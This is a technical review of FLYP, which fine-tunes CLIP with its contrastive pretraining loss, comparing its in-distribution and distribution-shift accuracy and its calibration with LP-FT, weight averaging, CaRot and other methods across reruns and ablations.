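Most of the experiments used CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. The baselines were linear probing, standard fine-tuning from the zero-shot head, LP-FT, and L2-SP, which penalizes moving the weights away from their pretrained values.

For iWildCam and FMoW, the team tried five learning rates from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, each with five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). ImageNet takes more compute, so they tried only three learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ and two weight decay strengths. They chose the settings and the stopping point by ID validation accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs without weight averaging, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

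| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD (five sets) | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning, zero-shot head | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 68.5 | 39.2 ± 0.7 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 48.6 | 35.3 ± 0.3 | 68.6 | 39.4 ± 0.6 |
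| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 | 40.4 ± 1.0 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 ± 1.2 | 68.6 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |

The 4.2-point gain over standard fine-tuning is an average over seven OOD test sets, and five of the seven are variants of ImageNet:

$$\frac{5\times5.4+0.6+2.1}{7}\approx4.2$$

The ImageNet sets account for 27.0 of the 29.7 points summed to calculate the average OOD gain. On iWildCam, FLYP's gain of 0.6 points is smaller than the uncertainty in its score. The gain on FMoW is more convincing, because the two confidence intervals don't overlap. If the three fine-tuning datasets were weighted equally, as Goyal and colleagues weight them for ID performance, the average OOD gain would be 2.7 points. FLYP's average ID gain is 1.8 points.

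FLYP and LP-FT differed by 0.04 points on the same seven-set average. FLYP was 0.3 points behind on the ImageNet sets and 0.9 ahead on each of the other two, where the intervals overlap. FLYP's advantage was in ID performance, where it beat LP-FT by 0.8 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on iWildCam.

On the ImageNet shifts, LP-FT ended up 5.7 points apart from standard fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, but only 0.3 points apart from FLYP, which uses a different one. How the head is initialized matters even when it isn't random. A zero-shot head starts at 68.3% on ImageNet and a probed head at 79.9%, so fine-tuning from the zero-shot head begins with more error to pass back into the encoder, or more "energy" in Ren and colleagues' terms.

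The learning rates are a weak point of the comparison. Neighbouring rates in Goyal and colleagues' search differ by a factor of ten, and Wortsman and colleagues found that a change of that size made a large difference to OOD accuracy. Goyal and colleagues also don't report which rate they chose for each method.

### What fine-tuning added to zero-shot CLIP

FLYP raised ImageNet accuracy by 14.3 points over the zero-shot model but average OOD accuracy by only 1.5. The gap between the two grew from 9.6 points to 22.4, compared with 26.6 after standard fine-tuning. The results for each test set show where the small OOD rise came from:

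| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 55.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning, zero-shot head | 81.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 58.7 |
| Standard, with weight averaging | 82.5 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 59.0 |
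| LP-FT, with weight averaging | 82.1 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| FLYP, with weight averaging | 82.9 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 60.8 |

FLYP's average gain came entirely from ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set most like the training data, where it gained 11.1 points. On the other four sets it lost an average of 0.9 points, and its loss on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R was 6.3 points. Standard fine-tuning lost an average of 7.0 points on those four sets, and LP-FT lost about half a point. So FLYP avoided most of the loss from standard fine-tuning, but it didn't make CLIP better overall at recognising objects in unfamiliar styles and settings.

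The gain on ImageNetV2 is also about what ID accuracy alone would predict. On the trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, a model with FLYP's ImageNet accuracy would score 72.1% on ImageNetV2. FLYP scored 73.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for standard fine-tuning and 6.5 for zero-shot CLIP. Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss therefore preserved little of CLIP's effective robustness on this test set.

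### Adding weight averaging

Goyal and colleagues also applied weight averaging to each fine-tuned model, trying ten values of $\alpha$ and keeping the one with the best ID validation accuracy. FLYP then clearly led LP-FT on the ImageNet shifts, by 63.2% to 61.8%. It was ahead on all five sets, with the largest gap (2.9 points) on ImageNet-A. The abstract's claim that FLYP beats LP-FT by more than a point OOD depends on weight averaging.

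Averaging also narrows FLYP's lead over standard fine-tuning across the seven sets, from 4.2 points to 2.0. On the ImageNet shifts, adding averaging to standard cross-entropy fine-tuning improved accuracy more than switching to FLYP's loss did. Standard fine-tuning with averaging reached 61.3%, compared with 60.2% for FLYP without it, at nearly the same ID accuracy.

The ImageNet results were similar with a second ViT-B/16, pretrained on the public LAION dataset. With that model, FLYP scored slightly higher than LP-FT OOD even without averaging. On iWildCam, a larger CLIP model with FLYP and averaging reached 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD, the highest scores reported at the time. The previous best, an average of more than 70 fine-tuned models, scored 57.6 and 43.3. The two results came from slightly different architectures, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

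Later reruns by other teams had mixed results. In *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2026) found that FLYP had higher ID accuracy than standard fine-tuning, averaged over 12 datasets. But in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), FLYP had lower ID and OOD accuracy than standard fine-tuning on ImageNet.

### With few labelled images

Some of FLYP's larger gains came with small training sets. In Rendered SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative from an image of the text. With 32 examples per class, FLYP scored 68.0%, LP-FT 63.6% and standard fine-tuning 63.4%. With only four per class, the three methods scored within half a point of each other. On PatchCamelyon, which tests whether a model can detect tumour tissue in microscope images, FLYP led standard fine-tuning by 3.8 points with four examples per class and by 1.2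 with 32. These scores vary a lot with the choice of examples, so each is an average over 50 random draws.

Both tasks use ID test data, so they show how well FLYP learns from little data, not how robust it is. The few-shot ImageNet experiments did measure OOD accuracy. With weight averaging, FLYP beat LP-FT by 1.5 points with four images per class and by 0.8 points with 16.

FLYP was also the most accurate method on five of six full-sized datasets, again in-distribution. But where standard fine-tuning did badly, LP-FT usually regained the lost accuracy too. On a dataset of car models, standard fine-tuning scored 84.4%, LP-FT 89.4% and FLYP 89.6%.

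### Taking the method apart

FLYP differs from standard fine-tuning in several ways at once, so Goyal and colleagues changed them one by one.

| Change to FLYP | Effect on ID score | Effect on OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over all classes, still training both encoders | iWildCam −2 | iWildCam −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | iWildCam −2.5 | iWildCam −1.3 |
| Same-class captions no longer count as wrong answers | PatchCamelyon −1.3 | Not tested |
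| One caption template instead of 80 | ImageNet unchanged | ImageNet unchanged |
| Standard cross-entropy added with equal weight | iWildCam −2.6, FMoW +0.5 | iWildCam −0.5, FMoW −1.3 |
| Standard cross-entropy added with ten times the weight | iWildCam −5.0, FMoW −0.1 | iWildCam −2.7, FMoW −1.3 |
| Batches half the size | About the same on ImageNet and iWildCam | ImageNet −1, FMoW −0.5, iWildCam about the same |

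The first two changes and the addition of cross-entropy also made results worse on ImageNet, for which Goyal and colleagues plot curves but give no numbers.

The first row tests the loss most directly. This variant uses the text encoder's embeddings of every class name as the head and trains both encoders with cross-entropy. It starts from the same function as FLYP and updates the same encoders but did worse, so training the text encoder can't fully explain FLYP's advantage. The contrastive loss isn't enough without training the text encoder, either. In the second row, freezing that encoder lowered ID performance on iWildCam by as much as FLYP's entire lead over LP-FT.

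The evidence is weaker for OOD performance. The iWildCam drops in the first two rows are 0.6 and 1.3 points, and FLYP's confidence interval on that test was ±1.2. FLYP's own score also varies within the paper, from 35.6 in the main comparison to 38.1 in the experiment that added cross-entropy. The evidence that the loss itself affects robustness therefore comes mainly from the ImageNet curves.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the gains seem to come from matching the pretraining process exactly, since no single change accounts for them. In their slides for the CVPR conference, they go further and say that subtle deviations from pretraining make accuracy worse. Their results don't fully support this. Going from 80 templates to one makes the captions even less like the varied text of the web, but it didn't reduce accuracy. FLYP's ImageNet batches are also 64 times smaller than CLIP's pretraining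 batches. The results would look the same if FLYP combined several useful ingredients unrelated to matching.

### Why masking repeated classes may have failed

A batch of 256 PatchCamelyon images has only two classes, so FLYP counts more than a hundred correct captions as wrong answers for every image. Masking those captions lowered performance by 1.3 points, which is the most surprising result in the table. Goyal and colleagues took this as evidence that matching the pretraining loss exactly matters, but some algebra suggests a simpler reason.

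Suppose that each class has a single caption, as in PatchCamelyon, and that a batch contains $n_c$ images of class $c$. The caption for class $c$ then appears $n_c$ times. For an image of class $y$, the half of the loss that compares images with captions becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_c$ is the image's similarity to the caption for class $c$, divided by the temperature. With two classes and 128 images of each, the loss is

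$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{128\,e^{s_y}+128\,e^{s_{\text{other}}}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{e^{s_y}+e^{s_{\text{other}}}}+\log128$$

The last term is a constant and has no effect on training. The rest is ordinary two-class cross-entropy, so the repeated captions do no harm in this half of the loss.

Masking removes 127 of the 128 correct captions from the denominator but leaves all 128 wrong ones:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{e^{s_y}+128\,e^{s_{\text{other}}}}$$

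If the model gives an image's correct class a 90% probability, the masked loss treats that probability as under 7%, so training keeps making large updates for images that the model already classifies correctly. The drop may only show that this unbalanced loss works less well than a balanced one, which wouldn't be evidence about pretraining.

Two other methods also change how CLIP's loss treats repeated classes. In *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners*, Liu, Li and Yu (2024) left same-class pairs out of the contrastive denominator and outscored a leading method that trains only prompts by 1.5 to 3.4 points on average. They also used cross-entropy from the zero-shot head, a penalty for departing from CLIP's original predictions, and weight averaging, so leaving out those pairs may not have contributed to the gain. Enomoto and Yamaguchi added a term that pulls same-class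 pairs together and scored slightly above FLYP (82.1% against 81.5% with a ResNet-50), but they also gave every image a detailed machine-written caption. Neither result isolates the treatment of repeated classes, but both fit poorly with the idea that any departure from the pretraining loss is harmful.

### Rare animals and the class counts

The same formula raises a question about iWildCam, where FLYP had its largest ID gain. Some species appear in far more photos than others, but macro F1 weights every species equally. Ordinary cross-entropy encourages a model to favour common species because those guesses are usually right in training.

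In FLYP's loss, the factor $n_c$ gives common species more weight in the denominator, so the similarities don't need to reflect how common each species is. At test time, the model compares the similarities without this factor, so it is less likely to reject a rare species merely because it is rare.

Researchers who work on unbalanced datasets use almost the same loss on purpose. They call it Balanced Softmax, and *Class Instance Balanced Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023) gives it as

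$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c}}$$

with each $n_c$ counted over the whole training set. The extra $n_y$ in the numerator adds only a constant for each image. In FLYP the counts come from one batch, so they are noisy and many species have a count of zero, but the correction works in the same direction. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) explains that putting class frequencies in the denominator makes training better suited to a test that weights classes equally.

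Neither standard fine-tuning nor the cross-entropy version of FLYP has this correction. Part of FLYP's lead on iWildCam could come from the correction, regardless of how CLIP was pretrained. Comparing FLYP with a Balanced Softmax baseline would have tested this, but Goyal and colleagues didn't include one. The correction can't explain the ImageNet results, because ImageNet has roughly the same number of training images in each class.

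On ImageNet, FLYP still differs from its cross-entropy version in two other ways. Cross-entropy compares each image with all 1,000 classes at every step, while FLYP compares it only with the classes in the batch, about 400 for a random batch of 512. FLYP's contrastive loss also has a second half, absent from ordinary classification, that compares each caption with all the images in the batch. Goyal and colleagues never trained with one half alone, so their ablations don't show which difference helps.

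### The temperature is part of the loss

Keeping the loss formula also still requires choosing a temperature, $\tau$. Goyal and colleagues write the loss without one, and none of their ablations change it. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that temperature can determine whether more contrastive training helps or harms. They trained CLIP's image encoder for one pass over 3 million captioned web images, keeping the text encoder frozen, and measured zero-shot accuracy averaged over 12 datasets. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.9% with $\tau=0.07$, the starting value in CLIP's pretraining, but rose to 62.9% with $\tau=0.01$.

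The reason is how strongly the loss reacts to wrong captions that the model already ranks below the right one. If the right caption is ahead by a similarity of $\Delta$, the gradient from a wrong caption is at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

For a lead of 0.1, this limit is about 3.4 at $\tau=0.07$ and 0.005 at $\tau=0.01$. At 0.01, pairs that CLIP already separates well have almost no effect on the weights, and training concentrates on the few pairs it separates poorly. At 0.07, nearly every pair keeps changing the encoder's weights, and the model loses more of what it learned in pretraining.

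This experiment used real captions instead of class names and didn't test FLYP. But it shows that the same loss formula can either preserve or damage a pretrained model, so any benefit from matching the pretraining loss may depend on a setting that the FLYP experiments held fixed.

Goyal and colleagues call explaining FLYP's success an open challenge. One of them, Raghunathan, proposes in the slides of a talk, *Rethinking fine-tuning to mitigate feature distortion*, that keeping the pretraining loss reduces the distortion of pretrained features. The FLYP experiments didn't test this explanation, because they measured accuracy and macro F1 but not how far the features moved.

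## Does the advantage hold in other hands and against stronger baselines?

Two later teams reran FLYP on Goyal and colleagues' ImageNet test and got almost the same scores. One of them also reran standard fine-tuning and got better results than the original, which reduced FLYP's OOD lead from more than 5 points to about 2. LP-FT still roughly ties with FLYP on CLIP ViT-B/16, and both score lower than several methods that keep cross-entropy but limit how far the model drifts from its pretrained state. The contrastive loss does better on a larger model and with few labelled images.

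### The ImageNet test, repeated

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest rerun. It introduces CaRot, which adds two terms to FLYP's loss, and compares it with older methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. The table's last column gives calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Loss | ImageNet accuracy | OOD accuracy (five sets) | OOD calibration error |
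|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | None | 68.3 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning, zero-shot head | Cross-entropy | 81.5 | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| LP-FT | Cross-entropy | 82.5 | 59.9 | 14.7 |
| FLYP | Contrastive | 82.7 | 59.4 | 18.4 |
| Lipsum-FT | Cross-entropy plus a penalty | 83.3 | 61.0 | 9.1 |
| CaRot | Contrastive plus two terms | 83.1 | 62.6 | 7.9 |

FLYP beats standard fine-tuning by 1.9 points OOD and trails LP-FT by 0.5, but its ranking against LP-FT depends on which LP-FT scores are used. In a second comparison, which leaves out ObjectNet, Oh and colleagues report lower LP-FT scores on every test set. On the four remaining sets, LP-FT is 0.7 points ahead of FLYP with the first scores and 1.2 points behind with the second.

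Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, got 59.5% for FLYP, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over three runs. Their table also lists 54.9% for standard fine-tuning and 60.3% for LP-FT, but those two rows match Goyal and colleagues' figures to the decimal on every test set, so they are almost certainly copied and don't independently confirm those results.

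FLYP scored slightly below the original 60.2% in both reruns, and the difference comes from ObjectNet. Its ObjectNet score was 58.7% originally but about 54.8% in both reruns, while its scores on the other four sets agree to within half a point. The later teams may have prepared the ObjectNet images differently. If so, comparing a new FLYP score with an old LP-FT score is unfair to FLYP. Without ObjectNet, LP-FT's lead in Suzuki and colleagues' table shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2.

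### Why the standard baseline varies

Standard fine-tuning reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy for Goyal and colleagues (81.4%) as for Oh and colleagues (81.5%), but their results differ by 2.6 points out of distribution and by 6.2 points on ImageNet-A. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these gaps, since FLYP's score varied little between seeds.

The learning rate is the most likely cause. Oh and colleagues used $3\times10^{-5}$, which lies between two of the three rates that Goyal and colleagues tried on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues' runs showed that ID accuracy differs little between such rates, so a team can end up with a strong or a weak baseline more or less by luck.

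The learning rates also differed between methods in the rerun. All the runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far a weight can move in one step, regardless of the loss. Standard fine-tuning ran for ten epochs at $3\times10^{-5}$, LP-FT had five epochs of full fine-tuning at the same rate, and FLYP ran for ten epochs at $1\times10^{-5}$. The product of epochs and learning rate, a crude measure of how far the weights could move in total, was three times as large for standard fine-tuning as for FLYP, and one and a half times as large for LP-FT. Part of FLYP's 1.9-point lead could therefore come from smaller steps. Running standard fine-tuning at FLYP's rate would have tested this.

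With so much depending on settings, it's less surprising that *The Geometry of Robustness* ranked FLYP below standard fine-tuning in 2026.

### A clearer win on a larger model

FLYP did much better on CLIP ViT-L/14, which has about three times as many weights in its image encoder. Oh and colleagues report 71.4% OOD accuracy for FLYP, against 66.0% and 64.1% for the two cross-entropy methods. LP-FT has the lower score in their main table, but standard fine-tuning has it in their detailed table, so the rows are swapped in one of the two. Either way, FLYP leads the better method by about 5.4 points. Suzuki and colleagues got 71.5% for FLYP on the same architecture.

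Nearly half of that lead comes from ImageNet-A, where FLYP scored 68.9% and the better cross-entropy method scored 56.0%. FLYP didn't improve much on the zero-shot model, which averaged 70.9%. It gained 8.4 points on ImageNetV2 but lost 4.0 on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. As with the smaller model, the contrastive loss mostly kept fine-tuning from reducing robustness.

On a small CLIP ResNet-50, the choice of loss made little difference to OOD accuracy, which was 42.7% for FLYP, 42.0% for standard fine-tuning and 41.6% for LP-FT. Zero-shot CLIP scored 42.5%. Results from these three models suggest that the advantage grows with model size, but the same pattern could appear if the learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ is too high for the largest model.

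### Accurate but overconfident

Accuracy doesn't tell us whether a model knows when it might be wrong. To measure calibration, Oh and colleagues sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 70% of them right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

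Under shift, the average calibration gap is 7 points for zero-shot CLIP and 18 for FLYP, so fine-tuning with the pretraining loss doesn't preserve the pretrained model's calibration. On OOD data, LP-FT is better calibrated than FLYP with ViT-B/16, but FLYP is better calibrated than either cross-entropy method with ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14.

Temperature scaling removes much of the difference. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen on ID data, which changes the model's confidence but not its answers. On ViT-B/16, it lowered OOD calibration error to 12.6 for standard fine-tuning, 12.2 for FLYP and 9.8 for LP-FT, but raised CaRot's from 7.9 to 9.3.

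### CaRot's error bound

CaRot's two extra terms come from a theorem about what limits OOD error. For a binary classifier $h$ that outputs a probability, the theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ID}}(h)+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}+\Delta+\text{sampling error}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is calibration error, measured as a squared difference. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined ID and OOD error that any single classifier of this type could reach. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the model's $d$ features on ID data, with each feature standardized to mean zero and variance one, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is its smallest singular value. A second inequality puts the same limit on the sum of OOD classification error and a term for how decisive the predictions are.

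The smallest singular value drops when features duplicate each other. With two features whose correlation is $\rho$, it equals $1-|\rho|$, so it is only 0.01 at a correlation of 0.99. A classifier could then rely on either feature and do equally well on ID data, but the choice matters a lot if the features become less correlated under shift. The theorem favours models with varied features and good ID calibration.

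The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee, though. The features all have variance one, so the singular values of $\Sigma$ average one and the smallest can't exceed one. The second term is therefore at least $d$, which is 512 for CLIP ViT-B/16, while the error on the left is at most 1. Oh and colleagues accept that the bound looks loose but defend it empirically. Across 111 small networks trained on synthetic data, the two ID quantities correlated strongly with OOD error.

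The theorem also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in ID and OOD data and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, so it is mainly useful for finding ideas to try.

### Self-distillation matters more than the loss

CaRot addresses the singular value by penalising $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which pushes the last weight matrix $W$ of the image encoder towards orthogonality. It addresses ID calibration with self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from a more slowly updated copy of itself.

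The copy, called the teacher, starts as pretrained CLIP. Every 500 steps, its weights $\psi$ move a little towards the current weights $\theta$ of the model in training:

$$\psi\leftarrow\alpha\psi+(1-\alpha)\theta$$

where $\alpha$ rises to 0.9 early in training. For each image, the teacher assigns a probability to every caption in the batch, and the loss penalises the model for departing from those probabilities. The same happens for each caption over the images. If the teacher gives a photo an 80% chance of being a zebra and 15% of being a horse, the model learns that horse is a reasonable second guess, which a plain label doesn't convey.

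Oh and colleagues also added the same terms to cross-entropy, which gives a useful comparison:

| OOD accuracy (%) | Loss alone | With orthogonality | With self-distillation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.5 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Contrastive | 59.4 | 59.5 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

Cross-entropy with self-distillation beats the contrastive loss alone by 1.3 points. Adding self-distillation raises accuracy by about 3 points under either loss, while switching to the contrastive loss raises it by 1.6 to 1.9 points, with or without self-distillation. So the contrastive loss helps here, but less than self-distillation, which is unrelated to the pretraining objective. Some of the contrastive loss's gain may also come from other differences in setup, because the cross-entropy runs follow standard fine-tuning, which freezes the text encoder and uses the higher learning rate.

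Adding the orthogonality term to the contrastive loss raises accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and adding it to cross-entropy with self-distillation lowers accuracy. The covariance part of the theorem therefore explains little of CaRot's success.

Softer labels don't explain the gain either. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the right class to all the others, improved calibration but left OOD accuracy at 59.6%, so the teacher has to provide something specific to each image. On ImageNet-R, self-distillation raised accuracy from 71.8% to 77.7%, the same as zero-shot CLIP.

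The teacher doesn't hold the model to its pretrained weights for long. Training lasts about 25,000 steps, or 50 teacher updates, so by the end the pretrained weights make up at most about half a percent of the teacher ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). Self-distillation seems to work by slowing the model's drift, especially early on, when the teacher still resembles the original CLIP.

### Other ways of staying close

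Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) needs no change to training. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, it raised the OOD accuracy of standard fine-tuning from 57.5% to 62.4%, nearly level with CaRot, and slightly raised its ImageNet accuracy. It also raised FLYP's OOD accuracy from 59.4% to 63.4%, but the contrastive loss's lead over cross-entropy fell to 1.1 points.

LP-FT gained only 1.7 points from averaging and ended at 61.6%. Its head starts from random weights and ends far from the text embeddings, so averaging it with the zero-shot head may mix two classifiers that work in different ways. Standard fine-tuning and FLYP avoid that problem because both start from CLIP's predictions. If this explanation is right, the predictions a model starts from affect how well it can be averaged with the original after fine-tuning, whichever loss trained it.

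L2-SP puts the constraint into the loss instead:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights. In Goyal and colleagues' comparison, it helped on the ImageNet shifts but hardly at all on iWildCam and FMoW. L2-SP treats every weight alike, although a small change to one weight can alter the model's behaviour more than a large change to another.

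Nam, Heo and Lee's *Lipsum-FT* (2024) constrains behaviour instead of weights. It trains with cross-entropy and penalizes changes from pretrained CLIP in how similar an image is to random strings of text. The strings don't name the classes, so the penalty preserves the general link between images and text. In the rerun, Lipsum-FT beat FLYP by 1.6 points OOD and 0.6 on ImageNet, with half the calibration error. A model fine-tuned with a task head and cross-entropy can therefore be more robust than one that keeps the pretraining loss.

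The optimiser can matter as much as a penalty. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every gradient. On modern vision models, SGD did substantially worse, especially under distribution shift. The large gaps occurred when the first layer, which converts patches of the image into vectors, had much larger gradients than the rest of the network, so SGD changed it the most. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, made SGD slightly better than AdamW.

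### Few labelled images

Freezing can go much further. Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024), in *SAFT*, trained only 0.1% of CLIP's weights. Their method averages the cross-entropy gradient over the training data, picks the weights with the largest averages and keeps all the others at their pretrained values. They tested it with 16 images per ImageNet class, on the usual shifts without ObjectNet:

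| Method | Weights trained | ImageNet accuracy | OOD accuracy (four sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | None | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Cross-entropy, both encoders | 149.6 million | 71.6 | 56.2 |
| LP-FT | 87.2 million | 71.7 | 54.1 |
| FLYP | 149.6 million | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 149.6 million | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| SAFT (cross-entropy) | 0.15 million | 72.7 | 61.3 |

The second and fourth rows provide some of the best evidence for the contrastive loss. Both methods train all of CLIP, including the text encoder, so the extra parameters can't explain FLYP's 4.3-point OOD lead. Goyal and colleagues ran the same kind of control on full datasets, but on iWildCam the OOD difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

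The rest of the table also suggests that limiting changes to the weights helps robustness. Training a thousandth of the weights with cross-entropy gave slightly higher OOD accuracy than training all of them with FLYP's contrastive loss, although FLYP was more accurate on ImageNet itself. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them, reached 60.5% OOD accuracy with 0.12 million trained weights. The choice of weights matters too. When Nguyen and colleagues picked 0.1% of them at random, OOD accuracy averaged 58.4% and ImageNet accuracy 68.8%.

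LP-FT's poor score probably comes from its first stage, linear probing. Sixteen images per class are too few to train a good 1,000-class head from a random initialization. With a smaller CLIP model, a linear probe on this data reached only 36.2% OOD, compared with 47.8% for the zero-shot head. LP-FT would probably have scored higher here if its head had been initialized from the text embeddings.

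An experiment on unseen classes also favours the contrastive loss. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP on 16 images from each of half the ImageNet classes and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen half was 68.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 69.1% after training with cross-entropy alone and 70.7% with their contrastive loss alone. On the classes seen in training, the contrastive loss was ahead by 0.8 points. However, the cross-entropy version kept the text encoder frozen, and the classifier weights for an unseen class come entirely from that encoder. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the contrastive loss and a trained text encoder, on new categories of ordinary photographs.

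### Fine-tuning on the unusual images

Most of these experiments train on ordinary ImageNet photographs and test on variants. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues trained on the variants instead. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one, measured the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The score is the average change in percentage points, so zero would mean no loss of robustness.

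FLYP performs poorly. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) in the table is similar to L2-SP but penalises changes more heavily for weights it estimates to be important.

| Pretrained model | Standard, zero-shot head | FLYP | EWC | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI data | −31.2 | −30.9 | −8.8 | −14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | −32.5 | −26.0 | −8.1 | −19.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, 12 million images | −7.1 | −4.4 | −8.8 | −8.3 |
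| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI data | −24.1 | −26.1 | −17.2 | −29.1 |
| SigLIP B/16 | −21.3 | −24.0 | −1.9 | −4.3 |

On OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the model used in most of the FLYP experiments, average accuracy fell from about 49% to 18% with either loss. Hwang and colleagues tested 13 pretrained models this way. FLYP lost less accuracy than standard fine-tuning on eight and more on five, and its average advantage was half a point. EWC lost far less on most of them. But the score doesn't measure how well each model learned its new dataset, so it favours methods that change the model little.

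Unlike CLIP's loss, SigLIP's pretraining loss scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. If the FLYP runs on SigLIP used CLIP's loss, they didn't match its pretraining loss, and the extra 2.7 points lost would fit the idea that matching matters. A newer version, SigLIP 2, lost 3.0 points more with FLYP. But OpenAI's ResNet-50 also lost more with FLYP, even though FLYP matches its pretraining loss.

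A contrastive loss evidently can't protect CLIP in conditions this harsh. The fine-tuning datasets are small, and Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on too few ImageNet photographs also caused severe losses. They trained with SGD, which can harm vision transformers, although a much smaller learning rate didn't prevent the collapse.

### What happens to CLIP's other abilities

Zero-shot CLIP can also classify flowers, aircraft or textures, and fine-tuning on ImageNet may damage those abilities even if it does little harm to accuracy on ImageNet's own variants. Suzuki and colleagues compared accuracy on ten datasets that test such abilities after fine-tuning on each of the three usual tasks. The pretrained model averaged 66.0%.

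| Average on ten other datasets (%) | After ImageNet | After iWildCam | After FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, zero-shot head | 35.7 | 50.2 | 44.6 |
| LP-FT | 51.0 | 51.6 | 57.9 |
| FLYP | 49.5 | 51.0 | 45.1 |

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, FLYP kept much more of CLIP's general ability than standard fine-tuning did. LP-FT kept slightly more than FLYP, although it never trains the text encoder or uses the contrastive loss. After fine-tuning on FMoW's satellite images, FLYP did barely better than standard fine-tuning and was almost 13 points behind LP-FT. With the larger ViT-L/14, FLYP did very well under ImageNet's shifts, but fine-tuning with it on ImageNet lowered the average across the ten datasets from 72.7% to 55.4%.

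### When the training images come from the web

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tried both losses on data very like CLIP's pretraining data and preferred cross-entropy. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, they tested whether generated images are better training data than real ones. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion captioned web images. For each of five tasks, they either retrieved relevant images from LAION-2B or generated new ones with Stable Diffusion, which was also trained on it.

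Geng and colleagues found that cross-entropy from the zero-shot head performed "better across the board" than the contrastive loss on each image and its caption, and they used it for all their main experiments. Yet for the retrieved images, the contrastive loss would have meant more pretraining on a relevant part of the original data, with the original kind of text. FLYP's stock captions are a much looser match to pretraining.

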